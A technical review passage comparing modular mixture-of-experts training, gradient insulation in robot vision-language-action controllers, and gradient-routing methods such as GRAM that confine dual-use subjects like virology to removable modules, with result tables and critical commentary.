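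### Does the full model lose anything?

Ai2's *EMO* (2026), the announcement of the model, claims that modularity "does not come at the cost of full-model performance". The figures in the paper are slightly less favourable:

| Test | Standard model | EMO | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 | −0.8 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 | −1.8 |
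| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 | +0.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 | −0.8 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 13.9 | 12.0 | −1.9 |

EMO is behind on four of the five. Any one of these differences could be chance, but the models trained on 130 billion tokens show the same pattern, with EMO ahead on MMLU and behind on the other four. A small real loss in performance therefore seems more likely than none. The loss is still small compared with the benefit of being able to delete three quarters of the experts, at least for someone who needs only one domain. Nobody has reported whether it stays this small in a much larger model.

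### Adding the constraint late

A developer with an existing model would like to know whether it is too late to make it modular. Wang, Bhagia and Min took the standard model after a trillion tokens of ordinary training and applied the pool rule only in the final 50 billion. These are the MMLU scores of both models before any fine-tuning:

| Experts kept | EMO | Pool rule in the last 50 billion tokens only |
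| --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

With 32 experts, the late version lost 3.5 points and EMO lost 1.4. With 16, they lost 6.9 and 2.9. Wang, Bhagia and Min emphasize that training with the rule from the start works better. But in the main comparison the standard model lost more than 10 points with 32 experts and about 15 with 16, so applying the rule to about 5% of the training data seems to have brought most of the benefit. The division of labour among experts trained without the rule can apparently still change later, even though OLMoE's router had settled most of its choices by 40% of the way through training.

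The team also fine-tuned a subset of 32 experts by itself, then replaced the corresponding experts in the full model with the tuned ones. The full model improved, but it did not do as well as the tuned subset alone. This may be because the 32 experts had adapted to working without the other 96, which compete for the same tokens in the full model. Branch-Adapt-Route retrains the router after every upgrade, which might also help here. Ai2 lists how to update modules without disrupting the full model as an open question.

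### Sufficient and exclusive subsets

All the EMO subset tests ask whether a group of experts is enough for a domain. They don't ask whether the group holds everything the model knows about that domain. Let E be all the experts, S the subset chosen for biology, and A the accuracy on biology questions with a given set of experts available. Then

- S is sufficient if A(S) is close to A(E);
- S is exclusive if A(E without S) is no better than the accuracy of a model that never learned biology.

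Suppose the 16 biology experts score 40% by themselves and the full model scores 43%. The other 112 experts might score 25%, which is no better than guessing, or they might score 42% because they contain much of the same knowledge. The first two scores are compatible with either result. The duplicate adders that Csordás and colleagues found are a small example of the second case.

In Branch-Train-MiX, the mathematics specialist scored 25.0 on programming before the specialists were combined into one model, about twice the original model's 12.8 and not far below the code specialist's 31.7. After the router stopped using the code expert, the combined model still scored 19.5, so deleting that expert would not have removed the model's ability to program.

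EMO's training also gives many experts the chance to learn the same material. The pool size was equally likely to be any number from eight up, so the average pool contained more than half of the experts, and nearly 80% of documents had a pool larger than 32. A typical biology document could therefore train many experts that a 32-expert biology subset would leave out. The tokens may still have concentrated on a few experts within the pool, but the subset tests can't show how strongly. Every subset also includes the attention layers and the shared expert, so any biology knowledge they contain would remain even if all the specialists were deleted.

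Wang, Bhagia and Min tested random subsets of experts, and accuracy quickly fell to chance as the subsets shrank. This shows that the experts are not interchangeable, but it is weak evidence of exclusivity. A random group of 16 may lack abilities that every task needs, whereas deleting 16 biology experts leaves the other 112 in place.

Running a biology assistant on a small computer requires only a sufficient subset of experts. Wang, Bhagia and Min also suggest switching off experts associated with gambling or adult content in applications for children, and restricting access to experts with risky biomedical knowledge. Those uses require an exclusive subset, and they present these proposals as future directions rather than results.

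Since Ai2 has released both EMO and the matching standard model, other researchers could run the missing test by deleting the biology experts from each and measuring the damage to biology and to other subjects. Deleting equally busy experts would serve as the control. If biology performance remained high, an obvious next step would be to try smaller pools. Only the experts in a document's pool learn from it, so a smaller pool keeps the document's contents from more experts, and a pool of eight keeps them from nearly all.

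## Robot controllers: whether the action module should retrain the vision-language module

Many robot controllers start out like the two multipliers in the example, with one module that already does its job and one that is untrained. The first is a vision-language model (VLM), which has learned from web images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them. The second is a new action module, which has to turn what the VLM computes into movement. Together they form a vision-language-action model (VLA). Developers have to decide whether errors in the movements should train only the action module or the VLM as well, and published results conflict.

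### From a camera image to a movement

A VLM can control a robot by itself if developers represent movements as tokens, but this is slow because the model has to produce the tokens one at a time. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, report that π0-FAST, a model of this kind from their company, Physical Intelligence, needs about 750 milliseconds to plan one second of movement.

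Many newer systems therefore add a smaller, faster action module. In Physical Intelligence's π0, this module has 300 million weights, compared with two billion in the VLM's language model. *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey by Kadam and Parsa (2026), describes action modules trained by flow matching as the current default in leading systems.

Flow matching starts from a recorded movement a and mixes it with random noise ε:

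aₜ = t·a + (1 − t)·ε.

The module receives aₜ and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the movement. If a joint should turn 10 degrees and the noise is 2, then at t = 0.5 the module receives 6 and should predict 8. When the robot is running, the module starts from pure noise and takes small steps in the predicted direction. In this example, ten steps of 0.8 lead from 2 to 10. The module does this for a chunk of future movements at once, so it needs far fewer steps than a model that generates every token in turn.

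At each layer, the action module attends to the VLM's internal representations, but the VLM never attends to the action module's. Gradients can still flow from the action module back into the VLM. Letting them through is called coupling, and blocking them with a stop-gradient is called insulation.

### How a new module can damage a trained one

Under coupling, the movement error reaches the VLM through the action module's weights. Those weights are random at first, so the gradient contains little information about which of the VLM's features the robot needs, but it still changes those features. The first multiplier had the same problem when its gradient contained the error that B had caused.

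Driess and colleagues told a robot running π0, which is coupled, to put a spoon in a bin, and it picked up a piece of trash instead. Physical Intelligence suggests on its website that the action module's gradients interfere with the VLM's processing of language, so the model learns other correlations first. Demonstrations contain many such correlations. For example, a picture of a messy table narrows down what a person would probably pick up next, so a robot can imitate the demonstrations fairly well while making little use of the instruction. Stulp, Bustamante and colleagues (2026), in *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?*, compare the problem to a tennis player who practises her backhand and gets worse at understanding her trainer.

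Random weights may not be the only cause. Robot data is much narrower than web data, and Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* that retraining a whole VLM on narrow data can erode its skills whether or not gradients come from an action module. Training the action module for a while before coupling it to the VLM should help if the random weights cause most of the damage, while continuing to mix in ordinary pictures and text should help if the narrow data does.

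### Where the stop-gradient goes

In an attention layer, each token has a query, a key and a value. The layer compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens, turns the resulting scores into shares, and adds up the values in those proportions. Let Q, K and V be the queries, keys and values of the action module, let K′ and V′ be the keys and values of the VLM, and let sg be a stop-gradient. Driess and colleagues compute the action module's scores as

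Q·sg(K′)ᵀ and Q·Kᵀ.

A softmax over both sets of scores gives the shares P′ and P, and the output is

P′·sg(V′) + P·V.

The stop-gradients on the VLM's keys and values are both necessary. The keys affect which positions the action module attends to, and the values affect what information it receives from them, so the movement error could reach the VLM through whichever one lacked a stop-gradient.

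Blocking the gradient would, by itself, leave the VLM without any training signal about movement. A VLM can learn to caption photographs without learning to judge exactly how far a gripper is from a drawer handle. When Driess and colleagues froze the VLM completely, the robot scored 0% at folding shirts. They therefore consider blocking the gradient sensible only if the VLM is also trained to predict actions directly.

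In a method called knowledge insulation, the VLM learns to predict the same movements as the action module, but as discrete tokens. A tokenizer called FAST produces these tokens by compressing each chunk of movement. The action module has no access to the tokens, so it can't copy the movements from them, and the robot doesn't generate them during operation. The VLM also continues to train on captions, questions about images and the locations of objects.

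The action tokens provide a second loss on the first module, like the one that kept the first multiplier at 2. That earlier loss required knowing the right value of a, but here the designers don't need to know what the VLM's internal features should be. The features only need to be good enough to predict the movement.

Unlike a frozen VLM, an insulated one therefore has weights that change throughout training, and much of that change comes from robot data. Anyone who inspected the VLM before training would have to inspect it again.

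### Results on real robots

Driess and colleagues compared knowledge insulation with several alternatives, including these:

| System | Action tokens | Movement error trains the VLM | Other vision-language data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge insulation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Joint training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Joint training, robot data only | Yes | Yes | No |
| π0 | No | Yes | No |
| π0-FAST | Yes | No action module | No |

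One test took place in a room that none of the systems had trained in. The robot had to open a drawer, put the requested objects inside, and close it. The insulated system did best, while the jointly trained system and π0 both had trouble following the instructions. π0-FAST followed them well but often failed to open the drawer.

In another test, the robot cleared a table, putting dishes in one container and trash in another. The jointly trained system also followed instructions well, as long as its training included the vision-language data. Removing that data hurt it more than it hurt the insulated system. The data was also particularly important when the robot handled objects it had never seen. The stop-gradient and the vision-language data therefore seem to protect some of the same abilities, and either can partly make up for the lack of the other.

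The best-known figure from this work is that π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated system to reach similar performance on the table task. Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues (2026), in *FineART*, credit this speedup to insulation, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of insulation, because π0 also lacked the action tokens and the vision-language data. The insulated system learned about as fast as π0-FAST, which has no action module to insulate against, so the tokens probably account for most of the gain. Training with both kinds of output adds about 20% to the computation in each step.

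The differences on public tests were smaller. On real tabletop tasks called DROID, knowledge insulation scored 0.55, π0 0.49 and π0-FAST 0.45, each with a margin of 0.09. On four groups of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, an insulated model trained only on LIBERO scored 0.2 to 1.6 points below π0's reported scores, although the two may not have had the same earlier training. Insulation seems to matter less when the robot is tested on the kind of task it trained on. In the company's own tests, each system had only ten attempts per task, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gaps.

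Other developers have since adopted the method. For example, Ren, Liu and colleagues (*LabVLA*, 2026) used it for a controller that carries out simulated laboratory procedures. They first trained the VLM on action tokens, then added an action module behind a stop-gradient.

### Separating the two training signals

Driess and colleagues never tested insulation without action tokens, so we can't tell from their results how much of insulation's success depends on the tokens. Hancock and colleagues varied the two independently, training driving systems with and without insulation and with and without a loss on the action tokens, while keeping the data and architecture the same.

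The vision-language module in these systems takes images from the car's cameras and writes a short rationale for what the car should do. The action module then predicts the car's acceleration and steering for the next 6.4 seconds. In every version, just over half of the training batches consisted of vision-language data.

The open-loop test measured the average distance between the predicted path and the path the car took in the recording. With action tokens, coupling made little difference, and on ordinary scenes insulation was slightly more accurate. Without them, coupling reduced the error by about 26% on ordinary scenes and 24% on unusual ones.

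In the closed-loop test, a simulated car drove 827 scenes five times each, and every movement changed what it saw next. Hancock and colleagues also varied the training order. Either both modules trained together from the start, or one of them trained alone for the first 100,000 of 300,000 steps. The scores measure how far the car progressed along its route:

| Training order | Insulated, tokens | Coupled, tokens | Insulated, no tokens | Coupled, no tokens |
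| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Together from the start | 0.600 | 0.703 | 0.425 | 0.601 |
| VLM first | 0.648 | 0.646 | 0.555 | 0.587 |
| Action module first | 0.597 | 0.625 | 0.538 | 0.604 |

When the modules trained together from the start, coupling raised progress by about 17% with action tokens and about 41% without them. The coupled system without tokens did as well as the insulated system with them. Hancock and colleagues interpret this to mean that the tokens and the action module's gradient can partly replace each other, since the VLM can learn what movement requires from either.

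Coupling still helped when the tokens were present, so the tokens were not a complete substitute for it. Hancock and colleagues did not establish why this advantage appeared in closed-loop driving but not in the open-loop test. One possible reason is that small errors can accumulate when the car's steering affects the situations it faces next.

Blocking the gradient without training the VLM on action tokens was the worst combination in all three training orders. Hancock and colleagues list two published driving systems that use this combination, Qwen-Drive-1.0 and UniDriveVLA. Both differ from the tested systems in other ways, but their developers have good reason to check whether the block is helping.

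### Training order and collisions

The highest score in the table, 0.703, came from coupling the VLM to a completely untrained action module. In the bottom row, the action module had already trained for 100,000 steps beside a frozen VLM before any of its gradients reached the VLM. If random weights in the action module were the main danger, coupling should have worked better in this row than when both modules started together, but it scored lower.

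The comparison is not entirely fair, because the VLM received 200,000 updates in the bottom row and 300,000 in the top row. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that early gradients from an untrained module do lasting harm to driving.

Training the VLM first is closest to how π0.5, the successor to π0, and MolmoAct2, a robot model from Ai2, were trained. In this order, coupling made no difference to progress as long as the VLM had action tokens. The VLM had already spent 100,000 steps learning to predict movements, so the action module's gradient may have added little.

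Progress along the route also isn't the only thing that matters in a car. These are the percentages of runs with a collision that was the car's fault, for the systems with action tokens:

| Training order | Insulated | Coupled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Together from the start | 8.7% | 9.0% |
| VLM first | 7.6% | 11.7% |
| Action module first | 6.1% | 9.7% |

A car that drives further has more opportunities to hit something, which could explain the small difference in the top row. But it can't explain the difference in the middle row, where both cars drove about 129 metres on average. Without action tokens, coupling instead reduced at-fault collisions in every training order.

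The insulated system with action tokens and the VLM trained first had the lowest share of runs that ended off the road or in an at-fault collision, at 20.3%. The system that made the most progress had 22.6%. Each version was trained only once, so a difference of this size could easily be chance. But a developer who cared mostly about safety would have no clear reason to prefer coupling.

### Robot arms and a contrary report

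Hancock and colleagues repeated the experiment with simulated robot arms, using their own version of π0.5 and the released code for MolmoAct2. Both modules trained together from the start. Each system attempted three tasks, such as stacking blocks on a tray, 50 times each. The scores give the average share of a task's stages that the robot completed:

| Version | π0.5 design | MolmoAct2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
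| Insulated, tokens | 19.5% | 22.0% |
| Coupled, tokens | 30.7% | 24.3% |
| Insulated, no tokens | 10.3% | 14.5% |
| Coupled, no tokens | 32.9% | 36.5% |

Coupling helped in all four comparisons, and again it helped most without action tokens. Unlike in driving, the coupled systems did better without the tokens. The tokens evidently help when they are the VLM's only source of information about movement, but they may compete with the action module's gradient when both are present.

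The published versions of the two models, which trained the VLM first and used insulation, scored 40.0% and 32.9%. This is not strong evidence for insulation, because the published π0.5 had learned from more than 10,000 hours of robot data, while Hancock and colleagues relied mainly on a 350-hour dataset. The published π0.5's score also comes from another team's evaluation.

The robotics company X Square Robot had already favoured coupling. Its *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) presents a model with four billion weights, built on a VLM with three billion and trained on more than 20 types of robot. According to Hancock and colleagues, coupling gave this model better control than insulation did, even though the VLM also trained on action tokens and vision-language data. Driess and colleagues used the same two kinds of training data, so one might expect the same result.

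The two projects used different data, starting weights and training procedures, any of which could have reversed the result. In the driving experiments, for example, changing only the training order eliminated a 17% advantage for coupling when action tokens were present.

### Whether the old skills survive

Most of these results measure how well the whole robot or car performs, so they don't show whether the VLM still has the skills it started with. Preserving those skills was the original reason for insulating it. A coupled VLM could give the action module better information while forgetting much of what it knew about the rest of the world.

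The tests also differ in how much they depend on language. In the robot-arm simulations, each scene always came with the same instruction, so a robot that recognized the scene could make progress without relying much on the words. In the drawer and table tests, the instructions determined which objects the robot should pick up. This difference may partly explain why Driess and colleagues found that coupling was harmful while Hancock and colleagues found that it helped.

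The driving rationales give some evidence about the VLM itself. A separate model compared each rationale with a reference answer and decided whether it passed. These are the pass rates on ordinary scenes:

| Training order | Insulated, tokens | Coupled, tokens | Insulated, no tokens | Coupled, no tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Together from the start | 64.7% | 64.9% | 56.6% | 63.5% |
| VLM first | 63.9% | 63.5% | 63.0% | 61.3% |
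| Action module first | 64.4% | 64.9% | 62.0% | 61.2% |

The only large difference favored the coupled VLM. When the modules trained together without action tokens, the insulated VLM wrote noticeably worse rationales than the coupled one, even though insulation is supposed to protect the VLM. The other gaps are under two points, which is less than the margin of error of about 2.6 points on each figure. On unusual scenes, the insulated systems scored higher in four of six comparisons, but with only 273 examples, the margins of error were about six points.

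Insulation therefore didn't reliably protect this skill. But every version of the VLM was trained directly on driving rationales, so the test measures a skill that was still being trained. A VLM could lose the ability to read a chart or identify a dog breed and still explain why a car should stop at a crossing. Hancock and colleagues acknowledge that the rationales don't establish whether the VLM kept its wider abilities.

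Choghari and colleagues tested insulation on real two-armed robots, and varied whether the VLM also learned to predict the next subtask in words, such as "pick up plate". All four versions trained on action tokens. Each made 150 attempts across six tasks, with a standard error of about three to four percentage points:

| Version | Successful attempts, insulated | Successful attempts, coupled |
| --- | --- | --- |
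| With subtask training | 28.0% | 24.7% |
| Without subtask training | 26.0% | 17.3% |

Insulation did better both with and without subtask training, but only the gap without it is large enough to suggest a real effect, and even that gap is less than twice its standard error. The training runs started from the released weights of π0.5, so the action module was presumably already trained. If the effect is real, random initial weights in the action module are therefore unlikely to be the cause.

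The weighting of the losses may be a factor. Choghari and colleagues gave the movement loss ten times the weight of the token losses, while Hancock and colleagues weighted them equally in driving. A heavy movement loss can dominate the VLM's training under coupling, but its weight hardly matters under insulation because the loss never reaches the VLM.

They also tested how well two coupled systems followed instructions, one with subtask training and one without. The robot had to put a donut in the left, middle or right bin, and only the instruction specified which one. The system with subtask training succeeded in all 25 attempts. The other succeeded in eight, about as many as expected from guessing, and chose the wrong bin in all 17 failures. A coupled VLM can evidently follow instructions well if its training keeps requiring it to use them. This fits the finding by Driess and colleagues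 that vision-language data preserved instruction following in joint training.

It is much less clear whether a VLM keeps skills that the new training data leaves out. Neither Driess and colleagues nor Hancock and colleagues report how well the VLM answered general questions before and after it learned to control a robot. Continued training on a skill can protect it, but a pretrained VLM has far more skills than any developer is likely to list.

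Insulation has an advantage that doesn't depend on these scores. The VLM receives no gradients from the action module, so it doesn't adapt to that module, and a developer could later attach a different one, perhaps for another robot arm. A coupled VLM, like the drifted multiplier, has adapted to the module it was trained with and might work less well with a replacement. Neither team tried such a swap.

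## Confining knowledge to removable modules

Insulation in a robot controller blocks the same gradient on every training example. Developers can also choose which gradients to block for each example, so that a text about viruses changes one set of weights and a recipe changes another. If this works, deleting the virus weights later will remove the model's knowledge of viruses. That would be a stronger result than the EMO tests, which showed that a few experts were enough for a subject but not that the other experts lacked knowledge of it.

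### A mask for each text

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed the general method. In its simplest form, gradient routing multiplies each gradient descent step by a mask m, which depends on the training example x. For a weight θ and a step size η, the update is

θ ← θ − η · m(x) · ∂L/∂θ.

A weight with a mask of 1 trains as usual, and a weight with a mask of 0 stays unchanged. The mask doesn't affect the prediction, because all the parts still run.

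A simple example is a model that adds the outputs of two blocks, a general block G and a biology block B. For a certain biology sentence, the output should be 6, but after earlier training G contributes 2 and B contributes 0. With the loss ½(G + B − 6)², both blocks have the same gradient, so ordinary joint training raises each by 2, to G = 4 and B = 2. Deleting B then leaves an output of 4, so half of what the model learned from the sentence remains. If a mask of 0 on G's gradient keeps G at 2, B rises to 4 instead, and deleting it returns the output to 2.

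This requires a label that identifies the sentence as biology. A developer with perfect labels could leave the biology out of training (data filtering). Routing has an advantage when some labels are missing. Suppose the labelled sentences have already brought B to 3, so the output is 5. If the next biology sentence is unlabelled, no mask applies, but the remaining error is only 1, and the blocks share it equally.

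| Training | G | B | Output after deleting B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary joint training | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| All biology labelled and routed to B | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Labelled biology routed to B, then unlabelled biology trains both | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Labelled biology filtered out, unlabelled biology trains G alone | 6 | – | 6 |

In the last row, nothing else in the model can predict the unlabelled sentence, so G learns all of it.

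### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Routing some of the data to a block creates features there that also help to predict related data, even when nobody has labelled it. This reduces the error on the related data, so training does less to build the same features in the rest of the network.

The example overstates the effect because B learns first. If labelled and unlabelled sentences alternate from the start, B moves at every step and G at every other step, so G still takes on a third of the change.

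Cloud and colleagues tested absorption on a model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories. They wanted to remove its ability to predict stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, which made up about a fifth of the data. They added neurons, routed the labelled forest stories to them, and deleted the added neurons after training. When some of the labels were missing, this removed the ability better than filtering the training data did. However, the model also became worse at predicting the other stories, and the damage grew as more data was routed.

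DEMix, an older design, did not show absorption. It gives each domain its own expert and runs only one expert per layer at a time. Unlabelled forest stories went to the expert for ordinary stories, so the forest expert was not running and could not reduce the error on them.

The missing labels in the forest test were chosen at random. Two other experiments used labels that covered only a narrow part of a subject. In one, the team routed only the word "California" to one of the numbers that a language model passes between its layers. After training, the words most closely associated with that number included Oregon, Colorado and Texas, which the team had not routed.

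In the other, they routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", in a model with 700 million weights. Deleting the routed neurons raised the loss by 1.69 nats on hazardous-biology text but by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so deletion alone was not selective. Further training repaired most of the general damage. Even after an attempt to restore the biology knowledge, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on biology text and 0.03 above it on web text. Excluding the 20 routed words from the calculation hardly changed the biology figure, so the effect extended beyond those words. The method is still hard to recommend for a large model, because it damages general performance and then needs more training to repair it.

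### Selective Gradient Masking

The earlier experiments blocked the gradient at a block's output, which also stops it from reaching earlier layers and leaves some general weights unprotected. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) instead uses Selective Gradient Masking, which calculates every gradient as usual, then sets the gradients for the general weights to zero before the update.

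The method reserves a few neurons and one attention head in each layer for the subject to be removed. Training then treats three kinds of text differently:

| Text | Reserved weights | General weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled as the subject | Run and learn | Run but don't learn |
| Confidently labelled as something else | Switched off | Run and learn |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | Run and learn | Run and learn |

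Switching off the reserved weights on some general text trains the rest of the model to work without them, so deleting them later does less damage.

The team first trained a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. When they hid the labels of 1% of the Spanish text, the method removed Spanish almost as completely as perfect filtering. However, the model learned English more slowly, ending at about the level that training with the 99% filter reached after 80% of its steps.

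They also measured how much of the unlabelled Spanish reached the general weights. With a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, the model was trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without a mask. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so in effect only about 0.7% of the unlabelled text had got through. A filter, by comparison, lets through everything it fails to label. The proportion that got through was smaller in larger models, but the largest had only 64 million weights.

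### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The next test used labels with real mistakes. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. An automatic classifier assigned one topic to each article, so an article about a medicine or a lake could contain a lot of biology without being labeled as biology.

They compared the method with two filters. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table gives the amount of ordinary training that would produce the same loss, as a percentage of a full run:

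| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General topics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 1% | 62% | 95% |

The filters exceed 100% on general topics because they replaced the missing articles with additional articles on those topics. Selective masking removed slightly more biology than either filter and kept much more of the related subjects than the strict filter, but lost about 5% of its training efficiency on general topics. Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on how much harm the last few percent of biology could do, which the experiment didn't test because it measured only how well the model predicted text.

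Relearning the removed biology was about as hard as it was for the filtered models. It took about seven times as much training as relearning after RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model.

Strict isolation can produce a module that is hardly worth keeping for trusted users. With the reserved weights still in place, the model performed only about as well on biology as an ordinary model that had completed 15% of its training. The small biology block had to learn nearly all of the subject by itself. A version with a larger block and looser masks reached 70% before deletion, but it retained 12% afterwards, compared with 1% for the strict version.

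### How GRAM trains its modules

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to make modules that are both useful and easy to remove, using a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). They wanted to control which users have access to particular knowledge. For example, a vaccine laboratory might receive a model with its virology module on, while other users receive the same model with that module deleted.

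GRAM adds a small group of extra neurons to the feed-forward network in every layer for each restricted subject. The groups for one subject make up its module. If h is the input to the layer, the output is

core(h) + Σᵢ mᵢ · moduleᵢ(h),

where mᵢ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. No router chooses among the modules. During training the label of the text decides, and afterwards the developer does.

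When the model trains on virology text, both the general weights and the virology module run. The module learns from every batch of this text, but the general weights, which include the attention layers and embeddings, learn from a random subset and stay frozen for the rest. The probability of updating the general weights on a batch was 0.3 in the experiments on stories and 0.5 in those on real data. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies this procedure by describing the general weights as frozen on all such text.

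Occasionally letting the general weights learn from virology data makes the model better at virology, but more virology knowledge remains after the module is deleted. In the two-block example, updating G with probability 0.5 would put about a third of the change in G.

General text always trains the general weights. On some batches, one module, chosen at random, is also switched on and trained. Without this step, a virology module would never learn to handle text unrelated to viruses. In a test on stories, a model trained without it reached a compute ratio (defined below) of 0.98 on general stories with every module off, but only 0.87 with a module on.

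Switching on a random module for every general batch caused the opposite problem. The general weights came to depend on having a module switched on, and the ratio fell to 0.79 with all modules off. Switching one on with a moderate probability instead avoids most of this co-adaptation. The main experiments used a probability of 0.5 on stories and 0.2 on real data.

### Compute ratio

A difference in loss is hard to interpret, because loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later. Roland and colleagues therefore ask when an ordinary model, trained on all the data, reached the same loss. The compute ratio is

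steps the ordinary model needed to reach that loss ÷ steps in its full training run.

Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps, and its loss on virology text falls to 2.3 at step 4,000, 2.02 at step 9,500 and 2.0 at the end. If a GRAM model has a loss of 2.3 without its virology module, its compute ratio on virology is 4,000/10,000, or 0.4. If switching the module on lowers the loss to 2.02, the ratio rises to 0.95. In practice the team fits a smooth curve to the ordinary model's losses and reads the step counts from it, so a model that does better than the ordinary one can score above 1.

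A model never trained on virology papers can still predict much of their grammar and common vocabulary, so even perfect removal gives a ratio well above zero. A ratio of 0.4 therefore doesn't mean that the model has 40% of the knowledge. The useful comparison is with a model trained on filtered data.

### Children's stories

The first GRAM experiment trained a model with 26 million weights on two million children's stories covering 48 topics. Four of the topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, each had their own module. The model had five configurations with at most one module on, and matching them by filtering the training data required training five separate models.

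The team also tested LoRA, a common way to adapt a finished model by training small additional matrices. They trained a model on the general stories, froze it, and gave it a separate LoRA adapter for each topic. They also compared against MaxEnt, a method meant to suppress a topic after the model has learned it.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after attempted relearning |
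| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM was within about 0.02 of filtering on every measure. On removed topics, its ratio was 0.77, compared with 0.78 for the filtered models, which had never seen those topics. Both ratios are high because children's stories resemble each other whatever they are about. LoRA scored lower on removed topics, but this is less impressive because its general model was also weaker.

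Removing a module changed what GRAM wrote. Given the start of a story in which a boy hears a strange whirring outside his house, GRAM continued with a small alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

GRAM also worked with more modules. As the number of topics with a module increased from four to 20, the ratio for retained topics stayed at about 0.9, while the ratio for removed topics rose slightly but stayed between 0.65 and 0.74.

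### Four dual-use subjects

Roland and colleagues then trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects, or 0.25% of the data per subject. Three of the subjects (virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics) are dual-use, meaning that the knowledge can be used to help or to harm. The fourth was the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialized code that a developer might want to restrict. The general data included ordinary scientific papers so that a model without the virology module would not do badly only because it had never seen the format of a paper.

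GRAM and LoRA both came close to filtering's results on general text, the kept subjects and the removed subjects. With its module on, GRAM reached a ratio of about 0.98 on virology. The removed subjects were about as hard to relearn as they were in filtered models, whereas relearning reversed most of MaxEnt's suppression. Filtering needed a separate training run for each of the five configurations, while GRAM needed one run for all five.

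LoRA did well even though its adapters never train together with the general weights, which are already frozen. If a developer needs only one removable subject at a time and the labels are good, training the parts in sequence seems to work as well as routing. Roland and colleagues warn that LoRA suited their small amounts of specialized text and may not do as well when there is more to learn.

### Several modules at once

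With all four modules switched on, GRAM's virology score was the same as with the virology module alone, although it had never trained with all four on. Adding the other adapters to LoRA made its results worse in every category.

In principle, four modules that combine freely give 2⁴ = 16 configurations from one training run. The main comparison covers just two cases, virology alone and all four subjects together, so applying its results to pairs and triples is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

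Roland and colleagues don't have a clear explanation for GRAM's advantage. It doesn't seem to come from the shape of the added parts, because versions of GRAM built with LoRA adapters scored about the same as the standard version in a smaller test. Part of the reason may be that GRAM switches on unrelated modules during general training, which trains each module not to interfere with the handling of text outside its subject. But GRAM switches on only one of these modules at a time, so this is not a full explanation.

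### Training with half the labels

In another test, the team removed the labels from half of the training data. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled half as general text. GRAM switched on every module for unlabelled text and let all the weights learn. These are the ratios with all the modules or adapters removed:

| Method | General text | Restricted subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |
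| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| LoRA | 0.99 | 0.85 |

GRAM removed much more, with a small loss of general performance. Absorption predicts this result, although the team did not test the mechanism directly. The models in this test had about 400 million weights, and GRAM needed much smaller modules than usual to perform well. The result therefore doesn't show that the 800-million-weight model would have performed equally well without changes.

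The missing labels were again a random half. A real classifier probably misses certain kinds of text more than others, such as a dangerous method described in an old chemistry paper without any of the usual keywords. If no labelled example resembles that paper, the virology module may have no features that help predict it, in which case the general weights will learn it. The experiments with "California" and the 20 virology words suggest that absorption can extend beyond the labels, but they don't show how far.

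### From 50 million to five billion weights

Roland and colleagues trained GRAM models at seven sizes, increasing the data in proportion and keeping the four subjects at 1% of the general data. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. As the models grew, the compute ratio for removed subjects fell and relearning recovered less. The five-billion-weight model scored unusually high on virology with the module on, which they attribute to a change in how they combined gradients during training. They trained the two largest models only once each.

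The falling ratio is relative to an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out in their summary of the work that larger models remain better at the removed subject in absolute terms. Suppose a small model has a virology loss of 3.0 with its module and 3.1 without it, while a large model has losses of 2.0 and 2.4. The large model gets worse by more when its module is deleted, but even then it predicts virology better than the small model does with its module. A regulator who cares about what a model can help someone do would want the absolute figure, and "removal improves with scale" could easily mislead them.

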